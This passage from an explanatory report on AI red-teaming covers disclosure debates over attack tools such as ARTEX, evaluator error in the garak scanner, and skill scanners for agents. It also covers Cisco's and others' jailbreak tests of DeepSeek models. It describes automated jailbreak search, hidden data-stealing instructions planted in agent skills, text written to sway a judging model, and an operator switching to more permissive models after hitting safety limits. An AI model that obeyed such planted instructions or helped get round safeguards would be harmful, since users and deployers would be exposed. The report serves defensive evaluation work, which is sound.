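AI models are also repaired differently from conventional software. When Citrix fixed its flaws, each customer had to install the update. According to Anvilogic, the number of exposed NetScaler systems fell sharply from nearly 28,000 within a week, but thousands remained vulnerable. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once. But the change may block one wording of an attack and miss another, whereas a software update normally closes the specific flaw. A published probe can stop working against a popular hosted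 model within days but still work for years against an old downloaded copy.

How a tool chooses its attacks also matters. ARTEX looks for weaknesses and decides what to do next, which no static scanner does. An adaptive scanner such as PyRIT comes closer, but it tests only conversations or applications unless someone connects it to tools for breaking into networks.

Once a tool for attacking networks or models is public, though, its owner can't recall it, so the owner has to judge the risk before the first release. ARTEX's developer removed the original code on 8 October. Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, quotes the developer's promise to release no further versions because of the misuse. By then, users had made copies, and others have since published translations and a commercial edition.

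### The precedents of SATAN and Metasploit

People in computer security had this dispute long before language models existed. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which checked computers on a network for known weaknesses and reported them without exploiting them. Because anyone could point the program at somebody else's network, some newspapers and security specialists predicted a wave of break-ins, which did not come.

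SATAN caused no disaster, but its benefits were limited too. In late 1996, Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites using non-intrusive checks similar to SATAN's and found serious potential weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of them. Administrators had been able to find such faults for free for more than a year and a half, yet most of the known holes were still open, perhaps because many organisations had nobody to repair them.

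Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, went further than SATAN by including exploits, working code that takes advantage of a flaw. Criminals and the testers companies hire to attack their networks have used it ever since. Its defenders argue that a working exploit proves that a weakness is real, which a scanner's warning doesn't. A manager who has dismissed a warning may act after seeing a tester get in.

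Osama accepted the comparison between HexStrike AI and Metasploit but told iTnews that his tool adapts its strategy to the target, which is what worries critics. In an article reposted on longform.social, David Shipley of Beauceron Security, a security training company, calls the open release of CyberStrikeAI "irresponsible" and very different from earlier tools. A Metasploit user has to choose an exploit and know what to do once it works, while the new tools can make many of those decisions. Metasploit's long and mostly tolerated history is therefore weak evidence that ARTEX is safe to publish. That history is more relevant to a static model scanner, whose user still has to choose the target and work out how to use the result.

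### What studies of publication have found

The history of individual tools can't show how many attacks would have occurred without them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared software flaws that were disclosed publicly with flaws that were disclosed through a more limited process, in which the vendor was told first. It measured attacks using alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which monitor company networks for signs of attack. After public disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more of the companies, but the total volume of attacks did not change.

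The result supports a delay, since a company with a few more weeks can install a patch before the attacks arrive. But Mitra and Ransbotham compared ways of disclosing a flaw, which is not quite the same as comparing flaws with and without published exploit code. The alerts recorded attempts rather than successful break-ins, and an intrusion-detection system can miss an attack it doesn't recognise. The study also didn't assign flaws to a kind of disclosure at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Its data predate AI agents.

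*Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) matched records of flaws that attackers had exploited against databases of public exploits and of the kits that criminals sell to each other. A public exploit predicted real attacks better than the flaw's official severity score did, and an exploit in a criminal kit predicted them better still. This doesn't prove that publishing code causes attacks, because researchers and criminals may choose the same attractive flaws.

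Withholding the exploit may also achieve little once a patch is out, since the patch can reveal the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers and found a spike after vendors patched flaws that had not been public. Google's analysts have since found a server on which AI agents compared software before and after a patch, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved. If such systems spread, secrecy will give defenders less time than it gave the companies Mitra and Ransbotham studied.

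Publishing bad attack code can also waste defenders' time. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff still had to check them. A library of model probes has a similar problem if nobody has confirmed that its attacks succeed against any model.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

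The best argument against publishing a capable attack tool is that attacks have required skill, which has protected many organisations with poor security. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike argues in KJLH's *What is ARTEX* that would-be criminals used to have the intent but not the ability, which tools like ARTEX now give them. Skilled attackers gain less, because they could already break in. The main victims may be small firms that were never worth an expert's time but can now be attacked automatically for a few dollars. Those firms are also the least likely to download the tool and test themselves.

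But Meyers also says that ARTEX finds familiar kinds of weakness faster and in more places, so defenders already know the remedies. If attackers know the techniques too, keeping the tools secret mainly stops organisations from getting the tests they need. They may go on believing that their systems are safe until an attacker tests them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a security company has exaggerated a threat, and the reports on HexStrike AI show that such exaggeration is a real possibility.

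Much of the disagreement comes down to two quantities: how many defenders use a published test to fix a weakness, and how much the publication raises the rate of attack on everyone else. Let r₀ be the monthly chance of a successful attack on a vulnerable deployer before publication and r₁ the chance afterwards. If a share f of deployers fixes the weakness right away, publication reduces the number of victims when

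(1 − f) × r₁ < r₀.

Suppose 1,000 deployers have the same weakness and attackers succeed against 2% of them each month, which means 20 victims a month. After publication, 30% of the deployers fix it, leaving 700 vulnerable. If the monthly rate for those 700 rises to 5%, there are 35 victims a month and publication has done harm. If attackers mostly knew the technique already and the rate rises only to 2.5%, there are about 18 victims a month and publication has helped slightly. The number of victims stays at 20 if the rate rises to about 2.9%.

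ARTEX probably raised r₁ a lot, because it performs the attack as well as describing it, and f was probably small in the first weeks. An ordinary jailbreak probe is likely to raise r₁ less, because anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot and many jailbreaks already circulate. But f may be small here too if few deployers run scans or know how to act on the results. Nobody has measured r₁ or f for model scanners.

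### Delays, redaction and vetted access

One compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing is to delay release, as 0DIN does with its pre-disclosure probes. Mitra and Ransbotham's result suggests that telling vendors first delays attacks, but deployers without early access can't test for the weakness in the meantime. A fixed deadline limits how long they stay uninformed, whereas an open-ended delay gives the vendor little reason to fix the weakness quickly.

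Redaction means publishing what a probe tests, which models failed and how often, but leaving out the prompts that worked. Readers learn that the danger exists and can ask a vendor about it, and an unskilled attacker gets no prompts to copy. But a deployer can't test its own model with only a description, and outsiders can't reread the prompts as Chouldechova and colleagues did. An expert may be able to reconstruct the attack from a good description, but a small firm with no red team can't, so redaction can leave a skilled attacker better informed than the deployer.

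With vetted access, approved users receive the complete probes. This keeps the test useful and lets some outsiders check it, but somebody has to pay for the vetting and decide who qualifies. An established bank can prove its good faith more easily than an independent researcher or a small charity abroad. Approved users can also leak the probes. The vendor of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, has long restricted who may buy it, but criminals have used unlicensed copies for years.

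When a tool depends on an outside model, as ARTEX does, the model's provider can do some of the vetting. In the databases Check Point examined, one operator ran into safety restrictions on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and switched to more permissive Chinese models. One strict provider can slow an attacker only until the attacker finds another model that is good enough.

Whether to publish a model scanner's probes should depend on what a successful probe would let a stranger do. Old jailbreaks that produce offensive or widely available text can be published with their prompts, because secrecy protects almost nobody and prevents outsiders from checking the results. A new attack that makes e-mail agents disclose private data should be withheld for a short, fixed period, with early access for vetted deployers of such agents, including those that can't pay. The case for withholding is strongest for a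 system that finds its own targets and carries out the intrusion, and few deployers need one to test a chatbot.

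## garak: what happened when outsiders checked an open scanner

Publishing a scanner's code and prompts also lets outsiders measure how often its results are wrong. Researchers at the Japanese technology company Fujitsu have done this twice for garak, the free scanner that runs the tests in 0DIN's product. Both times they found that garak's evaluators mislabelled many replies, so some of the failure rates garak reports are far from the true ones.

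According to the encyclopedia article *Garak (software)*, Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen developed garak in the spring of 2023 and released it that June. The project moved to Nvidia's public code repository in November 2024. It now uses the Apache 2.0 licence, as does 0DIN's scanner. The developers claim on the project's home page, Nvidia's *garak*, that many companies have built successful products on the code. An error in one of garak's evaluators can therefore affect the customers of other products, unless the sellers have replaced that evaluator.

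### Re-scoring a scan from its log

The full garak log contains every prompt and reply, so an outsider can relabel the replies and recompute the attack success rate (ASR) without access to the target model, which may have changed or disappeared since the scan. Nvidia's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that garak also writes a separate "hit log" of the attempts it counted as successful. A reader can find false alarms in this shorter file, such as a refusal that the evaluator counted as compliance, but missed attacks appear only in the full log, among the replies that passed. If a deployer keeps only the hit log, no one can later find out how many attacks the scan missed.

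### Fujitsu's 2024 comparison

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak and three other open scanners, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners sent about 5,000 adversarial prompts. The researchers labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with those from the scanners' evaluators. All four scanners made notable errors. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% in the worst case.

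Some of the mistakes were trivial. One garak rule missed a successful attack because it matched only a name followed by a colon, and the reply omitted the colon. Model-based evaluators failed in other ways. In one conversation, the target model gave both a refusal and a harmful answer. The judging model identified the harmful content but scored the attack as a failure, because it interpreted its instructions to mean that any refusal made the attack a failure.

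The worst error rate, 37%, is weaker evidence about garak as a whole than it appears. It comes from a group of probes for which the researchers had labelled 90 prompts, all from the Goodside and Misleading families. But the only family their tables list in that group is a third one, Continuation, which supplied 2,852 of the roughly 3,950 garak prompts in the comparison. Fujitsu's later study found that garak's evaluator was almost always wrong on Misleading and very stable on Continuation, so the 37% probably doesn't apply to most of the prompts in the group.

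The researchers also left out replies whose success was ambiguous or a matter of opinion. Evaluators probably get those wrong most often, so their measured accuracy may be too high. The scanner versions and target models are long out of date, which makes the comparison mainly of historical interest. But its main recommendation still makes sense: regulators should set a minimum accuracy for evaluators, and a scanner that falls below it for a type of attack shouldn't qualify as a test for that type, even if it has suitable prompts.

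### The 2026 study

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, published a study of garak alone. They used version 0.13.2, in which 82% of the evaluators follow fixed rules, to test Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini against 25 categories of attack. They scanned each model three times with up to 100 prompts per category, for a total of about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs.

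The first step was to label every reply twice, once with garak's default evaluator and once with a language model, Grok-4.1, that had general instructions on what counts as a successful attack. The researchers then calculated a disagreement rate for each category:

D = (1/N) Σ 1[E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)], with the sum running from i = 1 to N.

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the model's reply, and E₁ and E₂ are the two evaluators. The bracket equals 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they match, so D is the share of replies on which they disagree. The researchers called a category unstable if D was above 0.05. They chose that threshold for convenience, but most categories were so far above it that a somewhat different one would have changed little.

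Of the 25 categories, 22 were unstable, and in six of them the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the replies. D ranged from 0.013 for Continuation to 0.97 for Misleading, which tests whether a model will support false claims.

A high D shows that at least one evaluator is often wrong about individual replies, but switching evaluators doesn't always change the reported ASR. If each evaluator flags 20 of 100 replies with no overlap, D is 0.40 and both report an ASR of 20%. The two rates can differ by at most D, which happens when all the disagreements go the same way. Any large D should concern a deployer that reads individual failures to fix them, while one that wants only the overall rate also needs to know the direction of the disagreements.

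#### Which evaluator was right

Disagreement alone doesn't show which label is correct, so the researchers had a third evaluator, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories and used its labels as the reference. GPT-5.2 received each probe's goal, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier labels. garak's evaluators agreed with the reference 72% of the time on average, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. Two other judging models, GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreed 85% and 82% of the time, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing Grok. A majority vote of all three judging models agreed 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone.

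The averages conceal enormous differences between categories.

| garak category | Agreement with reference: garak's evaluator | Agreement with reference: Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (support for false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malicious code) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Snowball (false answers to hard questions) | 99.0% | 99.3% |
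| ANSI Escape (terminal control codes) | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning (known malicious signatures) | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| TAP (automated jailbreaks) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay (repetition of training data) | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence probes account for about 60% of Grok's total gain over garak's evaluators. On the other probes, garak's evaluators average 81% and Grok averages 88%. A few bad evaluators are therefore a bigger problem than fixed rules in general.

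For Misleading, the evaluator was right only 2% of the time, far less often than random guessing would be. Reversing all its labels would raise its agreement to 98%, as good as any of the judging models. This suggests that the rule defined success incorrectly or backwards, and that somebody could fix it without paying for a language model. The researchers did not trace the cause.

garak's own evaluators beat Grok in the last four categories of the table, although the difference for ANSI Escape is negligible. Three of the four involve looking for particular text, such as a known signature, which a fixed rule can do exactly and a language model may do carelessly. TAP is different because Phi-4 reached 94% on it, so the problem there was Grok and not model-based evaluation.

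All the evaluators did badly on the Topic probe. Even the best judging model agreed with the reference on only 62.5% of replies, little better than a coin toss. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator does badly, the probe may lack a clear criterion for success and may need to be rewritten or removed.

#### What better evaluation costs

Replacing every default evaluator with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost roughly $14 to $15, but most of the improvement cost much less. Replacing only the few worst evaluators raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra $0.15, and replacing a second group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements, then fell slightly because the remaining evaluators were better than Grok.

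Nearly half of the tokens Grok read came from Latent Injection, a category with very long prompts, where Grok improved accuracy by only two percentage points. A deployer on a small budget could choose not to replace that category's evaluator. The researchers chose which evaluators to replace first using the same reference labels they then used to score the result, so another deployer should expect a slightly smaller gain. Prices will also differ for other judging models.

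### Weaknesses in the 2026 study

This study measures accuracy as agreement with GPT-5.2. If language models tend to make the same mistakes when they judge replies, Grok will agree with GPT-5.2 even where both are wrong, and fixed rules will look worse than they are.

To check the reference, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This supports the overall result, because even if every mistake by GPT-5.2 had favoured Grok and counted against garak's evaluators, a 7% error rate would still leave about 3 points of the 17-point gap. But the only labeller had a stake in the result. The first author could also have used the same 200 labels to score Grok and garak's evaluators directly, but the paper reports no such comparison.

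The check is too small to support conclusions about single categories, since its 200 replies cover 25 categories, an average of eight each. GPT-5.2 wrongly counted four replies as successful attacks in the Encoding category and three in ANSI Escape, because it accepted partial success where the human required the complete text. In such cases the study would have marked a correct verdict from a strict rule as an error, so its ranking of evaluators in those two categories is unreliable.

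Some of the paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its 25 categories, 100 prompts, three models and three scans allow at most 22,500 pairs, slightly fewer than the stated 23,000. An appendix gives a maximum of 1,800 per scan, or 16,200 in all. These discrepancies make the work harder to repeat, though they don't affect the percentages for each category. The paper prints GPT-5.2's instructions in full but doesn't link to the labelled replies, whereas Brokman and colleagues published theirs.

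A company that sold a rival scanner would gain if garak looked unreliable. Neither paper compares garak with a Fujitsu scanner or states whether Fujitsu has one. Whatever the motive, readers can test the findings by running garak themselves and re-scoring the log with any judging model they trust.

The accuracy figures are also for version 0.13.2, which was no longer the latest when the study appeared. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, describes new HTML reports and configuration options in version 0.14.0, released in February 2026. It mentions no change to the evaluators, but its summary is short and could have omitted one. Users of later versions would need to re-score some of their own results to know whether the study's figures for a category still apply.

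### Correcting a rate for evaluator error

An evaluator that labels most attempts correctly can still make the ASR very inaccurate. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts in a scan succeed. If the evaluator detects 80% of the 10 successes and mislabels 20% of the 90 failures as successes, it counts 8 real successes and 18 false ones. The scanner then reports an ASR of 26% when the true rate is 10%, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

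The false alarms dominate because there are far more failed attacks than successful ones. This evaluator would give a perfectly safe model an ASR of 20%. It would also understate the differences between models, reporting true rates of 10% and 30% as 26% and 38%.

The correction is simple if the error rates are known. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the evaluator catches, and f the share of failures that it miscounts. The reported rate q is then

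q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, p = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The formula fails if s equals f, because the evaluator then flags real successes and failures at the same rate and its labels contain no information. A negative result means the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has distorted the sample.

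The corrected rate is very sensitive to f. If f is really 20% but the deployer believes it is 15%, the formula gives a corrected rate of 17%. If the deployer believes it is 25%, the formula gives 2%. Dividing by s − f also magnifies the sampling error in q, in this case by two-thirds.

Borrowing error rates from another scan is risky because they can differ between target models. In the 2024 comparison, the margin of error for one group of garak probes was 26.4% on Command R and 13.2% on GPT-4o, although the prompts and rules were the same. This is probably because the models word their refusals differently. Error rates for an evaluator that uses a language model may transfer better, since Erez and colleagues found that the uncertainty from such a model's judgements depended mostly on the type of attack and varied little between targets.

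#### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Erez and colleagues publish the accuracy of each evaluator, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. They add and subtract the error rate from the reported ASR to get an uncertainty interval, so an evaluator with 80% accuracy gets an interval of 20 points on either side. The evaluator in the example has 8 correct detections and 72 correct rejections, so its accuracy is 80% and its interval runs from 6% to 46%.

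This interval contains the true rate of 10%, but it is much wider than necessary. Its upper end would be right only if all 20 mistakes were missed attacks, and its lower end only if all 20 were false alarms. The correction formula gives a single estimate because it uses the two error rates separately. The interval also leaves out sampling error and assumes GPT-5.2's labels are correct, so it can be too narrow.

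The paper gives ±33 percentage points as the largest such uncertainty. But by the paper's own rule, the interval for Topic should be about ±40 points, because Grok agreed with the reference on only 59.5% of replies there. An ASR with either uncertainty is useless for deciding whether one model is safer than another.

#### Measuring the errors in one's own scan

A deployer with the full log can estimate the true rate without borrowing anybody's error rates. Suppose a scan of 10,000 attempts produces 2,600 reported successes and 7,400 reported failures. The deployer picks 100 replies at random from each group and reads them. If 31 of the reported successes are real and 3 of the reported failures were actually successful attacks, the estimated true rate is

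0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.10.

Reading 200 replies takes a few hours at most and also shows which rules are failing and why. Both samples are necessary, because a deployer that read only the reported successes would estimate a rate of 8% and overlook the missed attacks, each of which represents 74 others in the larger group. Someone still has to decide what counts as a success, and two careful readers may disagree on categories like Topic.

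This method requires the transcripts, so a customer who receives only a percentage from a vendor can't use it. The customer could apply the correction formula if the vendor disclosed the evaluator's error rates on similar replies.

### The same dependence in scanners for agents

Evaluators matter even more for some of the newer tools that check AI agents. An agent can load a "skill", a package of instructions, scripts and settings for a particular kind of task. People share skills through public marketplaces, and some contain hidden instructions to steal data. A skill scanner examines the package's files before anyone uses it. It does not test a model's behaviour, but many skill scanners rely on a language model to decide whether the contents are dangerous.

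One of them is part of AI-Infra-Guard, a free set of tools from Tencent's security research team, Zhuque Lab. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Tencent's *A.I.G* also offers an invitation-only Pro version. The user chooses the judging model. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* reports that the tool's false positive rate, the share of clean skills it flags, ranges from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on that choice.

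The figures come from SkillTrustBench, a test that Tencent Zhuque Lab built with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) kept the scanner fixed and changed only the judging model. GPT-5.5 caught most of the bad skills but produced the 18.67% false positive rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised very few false alarms but missed more of the complex attacks. Two deployers who run the same open scanner with different judging models could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same skill.

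Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* bases its public scores on 556 of the full collection's 5,520 cases, and only 166 of those 556 are clean. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates therefore correspond to 2 and 31 false alarms. That gap is too large to be chance, though small differences between models on the leaderboard could be. A judging model can be good at both catching harmful skills and passing clean ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed only one of the 390 malicious or suspicious skills and flagged 11 of the clean ones.

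A false positive rate is the share of clean skills that a scanner flags. Help Net Security treats the higher rate, 18.67%, as the share of flags that are wrong, and concludes that nearly one flag in five wastes somebody's time. In a marketplace with 100 malicious skills and 9,900 clean ones, a scanner with that rate that caught all 100 would also flag about 1,848 clean skills, so 95% of its flags would be wrong. At 1.20%, it would flag about 119 clean skills, and slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags depends on how common malicious skills are as well as on the judging model.

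SkillTrustBench may also label some flawed skills as normal. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) scanned 130 skills that the benchmark labels normal with its own tool, which reported 87 problems in 45 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of these problems by majority vote. They judged them to be careless weaknesses, such as excessive permissions, and found no deliberate attacks. Since the benchmark counts insecure coding as a risk, some of GPT-5.5's 31 false alarms may have been correct. However, the reviewers were assessing claims the tool had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree.

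An attacker can also write text into the suspicious files to influence the judging model's verdict. Tencent's developers changed the scanner to separate the files from the model's instructions, but told Help Net Security that this was "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". This kind of manipulation doesn't work on a fixed rule, although an attacker who knows the rule can write files that evade it.

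#### Comparing skill scanners with the same judging model

Mecca and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin also compared their tool, SkillSecurer, with AI-Infra-Guard and open scanners from Cisco and Nvidia. They inserted a malicious instruction into each of 180 skill packages and ran every scanner with two judging models. Two of the scanners could also run on fixed rules alone.

| Scanner | Skills flagged with fixed rules only | Skills flagged with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Skills flagged with Claude Sonnet 5 |
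|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 7.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Nvidia SkillSpector | 40.6% | 80.0% | 99.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | No such mode in the comparison | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| SkillSecurer | No such mode in the comparison | 93.9% | 100.0% |

Every scanner did better with Sonnet, and changing the judging model made more difference than switching scanners. Some of that difference came from failed scans rather than poorer judgement. With DeepSeek, AI-Infra-Guard failed to complete 37 of the 180 scans, and the researchers counted those as missed attacks. It flagged about 92% of the skills it finished scanning, so most of its decline came from crashes or unusable output. Nvidia's scanner completed every scan, so its decline reflects poorer detection.

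A scanner can also flag a malicious skill without finding the attack. On a second set of 165 malicious skills, Nvidia's fixed rules flagged 80% but pointed to the inserted instruction in only about 30%. The other warnings were about something else in the package. A user who looked into such a warning and found nothing harmful might then install the skill. Mecca and colleagues therefore also measured how often each scanner identified the actual attack, and SkillSecurer again scored 100% with Sonnet.

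That perfect score deserves some caution, since the researchers were testing their own tool. They chose Sonnet because it had done best on the same 165 skills they later used in the comparison. They also checked SkillSecurer's answers with its built-in verifier and the other scanners' answers with GPT-5.6 Sol. When people reviewed 64 of GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions, they disagreed with 12, ten of which concerned AI-Infra-Guard. Every skill in the two test sets contained an attack, so the comparison could not measure false alarms.

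The comparison also covered only scanners that the researchers could run. They left out tools whose implementations were unavailable, and some that were unmaintained or had performed poorly elsewhere. Snyk, a security company, has a scanner that sends skills to a closed cloud service. It appears only in a separate analysis of 954 public skills, using verdicts that a marketplace had published. Snyk had flagged 326 of these skills, mostly under two very general rules, and only 61 remained flagged without those rules. The researchers could count the verdicts but couldn't change Snyk's judging model or give it skills with known attacks. Outsiders can run controlled tests like this only on tools they can run, so the published record of evaluator errors is mostly about open scanners like garak. A deployer that finds no error rate for a closed product has no reason to assume that the rate is lower.

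## Cisco's scan of DeepSeek R1: what a commercial result shows

Commercial scan results normally go only to paying customers. On 31 January 2025, however, Cisco published a test of DeepSeek R1 that used much the same method as its paid product, AI Defense. R1, a model from a Chinese developer, was in the news for matching leading American models at a much lower reported training cost. Cisco's AI security team and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania attacked the model and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

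The team came from Robust Intelligence, a security company Cisco had acquired. R1 is long out of date, but the result is still a good example of how much a reader can check when a vendor only outlines its method.

### Fifty requests and a private algorithm

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. An algorithm then searched for a jailbreak for each request. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. According to Cisco, the algorithm succeeded on all 50 requests, and the whole assessment cost less than $50.

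HarmBench supplied the 50 harmful requests in Cisco's test, and Cisco's private algorithm supplied the jailbreaks. Some press coverage confused the two, including Fortune (2025), which reported that the researchers had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts. Anyone who sends R1 only the plain requests is running a test that is much easier to pass and may get a very different score.

Cisco also attacked five other models, which ITPro lists as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. SecurityWeek reports attack success rates of 26% for o1 and 36% to 96% for the rest. Futurism reports that Llama had the 96% rate.

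All the models ran at a temperature of 0. Temperature only controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, which makes results easier to repeat but doesn't make the model more likely to refuse. ITPro wrongly took the setting to mean that the models would follow their safety rules as strictly as possible. A deployer whose chatbot runs at a higher temperature will get more varied replies to the same attack.

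### How much 50 out of 50 proves

Suppose R1 would give way on a share p of all such requests, and the 50 were independent draws. The chance of 50 successes is then p⁵⁰. An exact 95% confidence interval includes every value of p for which that chance is at least 2.5%:

p⁵⁰ ≥ 0.025, so p ≥ 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929.

The interval therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. A perfectly clean scan of the same size leaves a similar margin. If no attack succeeds, the main concern is how high the true rate could still be, so the usual choice is a one-sided 95% limit:

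(1 − p)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

A deployer with no failures in 50 tests could still have a system that gives way on about one request in 17.

Both figures apply only to the list from which the sample came. Because Cisco drew from a fixed list of 400 without repeats, its interval is slightly narrower, and at most 26 of the 400 requests could plausibly have resisted the algorithm. But HarmBench's creators chose those 400 requests themselves rather than drawing them at random from everything that attackers ask for. A retailer may worry most that its chatbot will approve a false refund claim. If nothing on the list resembles that request, testing more of the list won't reduce the retailer's uncertainty. The figures also apply only to the algorithm Cisco used, since a model that withstands one algorithm may fail against another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,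 warns that a badly chosen red-teaming tool can lead to false conclusions.

Cisco could have removed the sampling error for HarmBench by testing all 400 prompts, which would have cost less than $400 at the same price per request.

Persistence matters more than sample size here. Cisco counted a request as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it, but did not publish how many attempts the algorithm could make. Suppose R1 had resisted nine attempts in ten, and the algorithm had 60 independent attempts per request. The chance of a perfect score would be

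(1 − 0.9⁶⁰)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91.

A model that failed on the first attempt every time would get the same 100% as one that failed only after dozens of attempts. The difference matters to a deployer, who can block a user who makes dozens of suspicious attempts.

The comparison with other models is more informative than R1's 100% ASR, provided that every model faced the same algorithm with the same number of attempts. o1-preview's ASR of 26% means 13 successes in 50, with an interval from about 15% to 40%, so chance cannot explain the gap between it and R1. Chance could easily explain the gap between R1 and Llama, because Llama resisted only two requests and R1 none. If two equally weak models resisted two requests in total, the same model would account for both about half the time. A commenter under Cisco's post read a figure of 86% for GPT-4o off the chart. If that is right, GPT-4o resisted seven requests,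 and its difference from R1 is unlikely to be luck, but it still complied with 43 of the 50, so R1 was not the only unsafe model tested.

### What outsiders could repeat

HarmBench is public and anyone can download and run R1, so years after the test, an outsider can still attack the same model with requests from the same list. They can't do this with a hosted model once its developer has withdrawn it.

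Almost nothing else from Cisco's test is public. The post contains no code for the algorithm, no list of the 50 requests and no transcripts. The researchers say that the algorithm goes beyond Tree of Attack with Pruning (TAP), an automated method they had already published, and they promised a follow-up post. Cisco gives no error rate for its refusal-detection software, although the human check makes false successes less likely. It also doesn't say which size of model it tested. Besides the full model, which has 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek had released smaller ones trained to imitate it, with between 1.5 and 70 billion. One commenter asked which size Cisco had used and another asked for the procedure so that others could reproduce the results, but neither received a visible reply.

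An outsider can thus confirm that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but can't reproduce the 100%.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the test can't support this. Cisco named reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, among the possible causes. But o1-preview is also a reasoning model, and it resisted attacks best of the six models tested. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without each method. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safety training, as one commenter suggested.

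The post also recommends that companies buy third-party protection, which Cisco sells. Readers therefore have reason to examine Cisco's choice of test and the wording of its conclusions. They have less reason to doubt that the jailbreaks worked, because people checked them and testers with other interests later found similar weaknesses.

### Other results for DeepSeek's models

On the day Cisco published its 100% attack success rate, Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that another security vendor, Enkrypt AI, had obtained harmful content in 45% of its tests. Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* covers a later version, R1-0528, and gives an average pass rate of 40.4% across 39 test categories. The US government also tested R1-0528 in 2025 and published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek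 AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

A more recent test covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model refused every harmful request made directly but complied almost every time under attack.

| Tester | Model | Failure rate | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
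| Cisco | R1 | 100% | The algorithm found a jailbreak for the request |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | 45% | The test produced harmful content |
| Promptfoo | R1-0528 | About 60% | The model failed a test, averaged over 39 categories |
| US government | R1-0528 | 94% | The model answered an overtly malicious request under a common jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, without an attack | V4 Pro | 0% | The model answered a direct harmful request |
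| FAR.AI, with an attack | V4 Pro | 98–100% | The attack got past the model's safeguards |

These figures can all be correct, because each is the rate for a particular set of requests and a particular attack. V4 Pro's rates alone span almost the whole range. A deployer that tested it only with direct requests would have seen a perfect score.

Averages across categories are also hard to interpret because they depend on how many categories of each kind are included. In Promptfoo's report, R1-0528 passed 68% of the tests on security and access control but only 29% of those on legal compliance. Some categories may also have very few tests. The pass rate for malicious code was 6.67%, which is consistent with one pass in 15 tests. If there were only 15 tests, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost 0% to about 32%.

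One of the attacks that worked on V4 Pro was already public and dated from an earlier DeepSeek model, so a library of old attacks can still be worth running, even on a new model from a major developer.

Jailbreak rates are also less important than the headlines make them seem for models that anyone can download. A criminal with a private copy can remove the model's tendency to refuse, and so doesn't need a jailbreak. The rates matter mostly to deployers, whose users can send messages to the model but can't alter it.

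### The US government's evaluations

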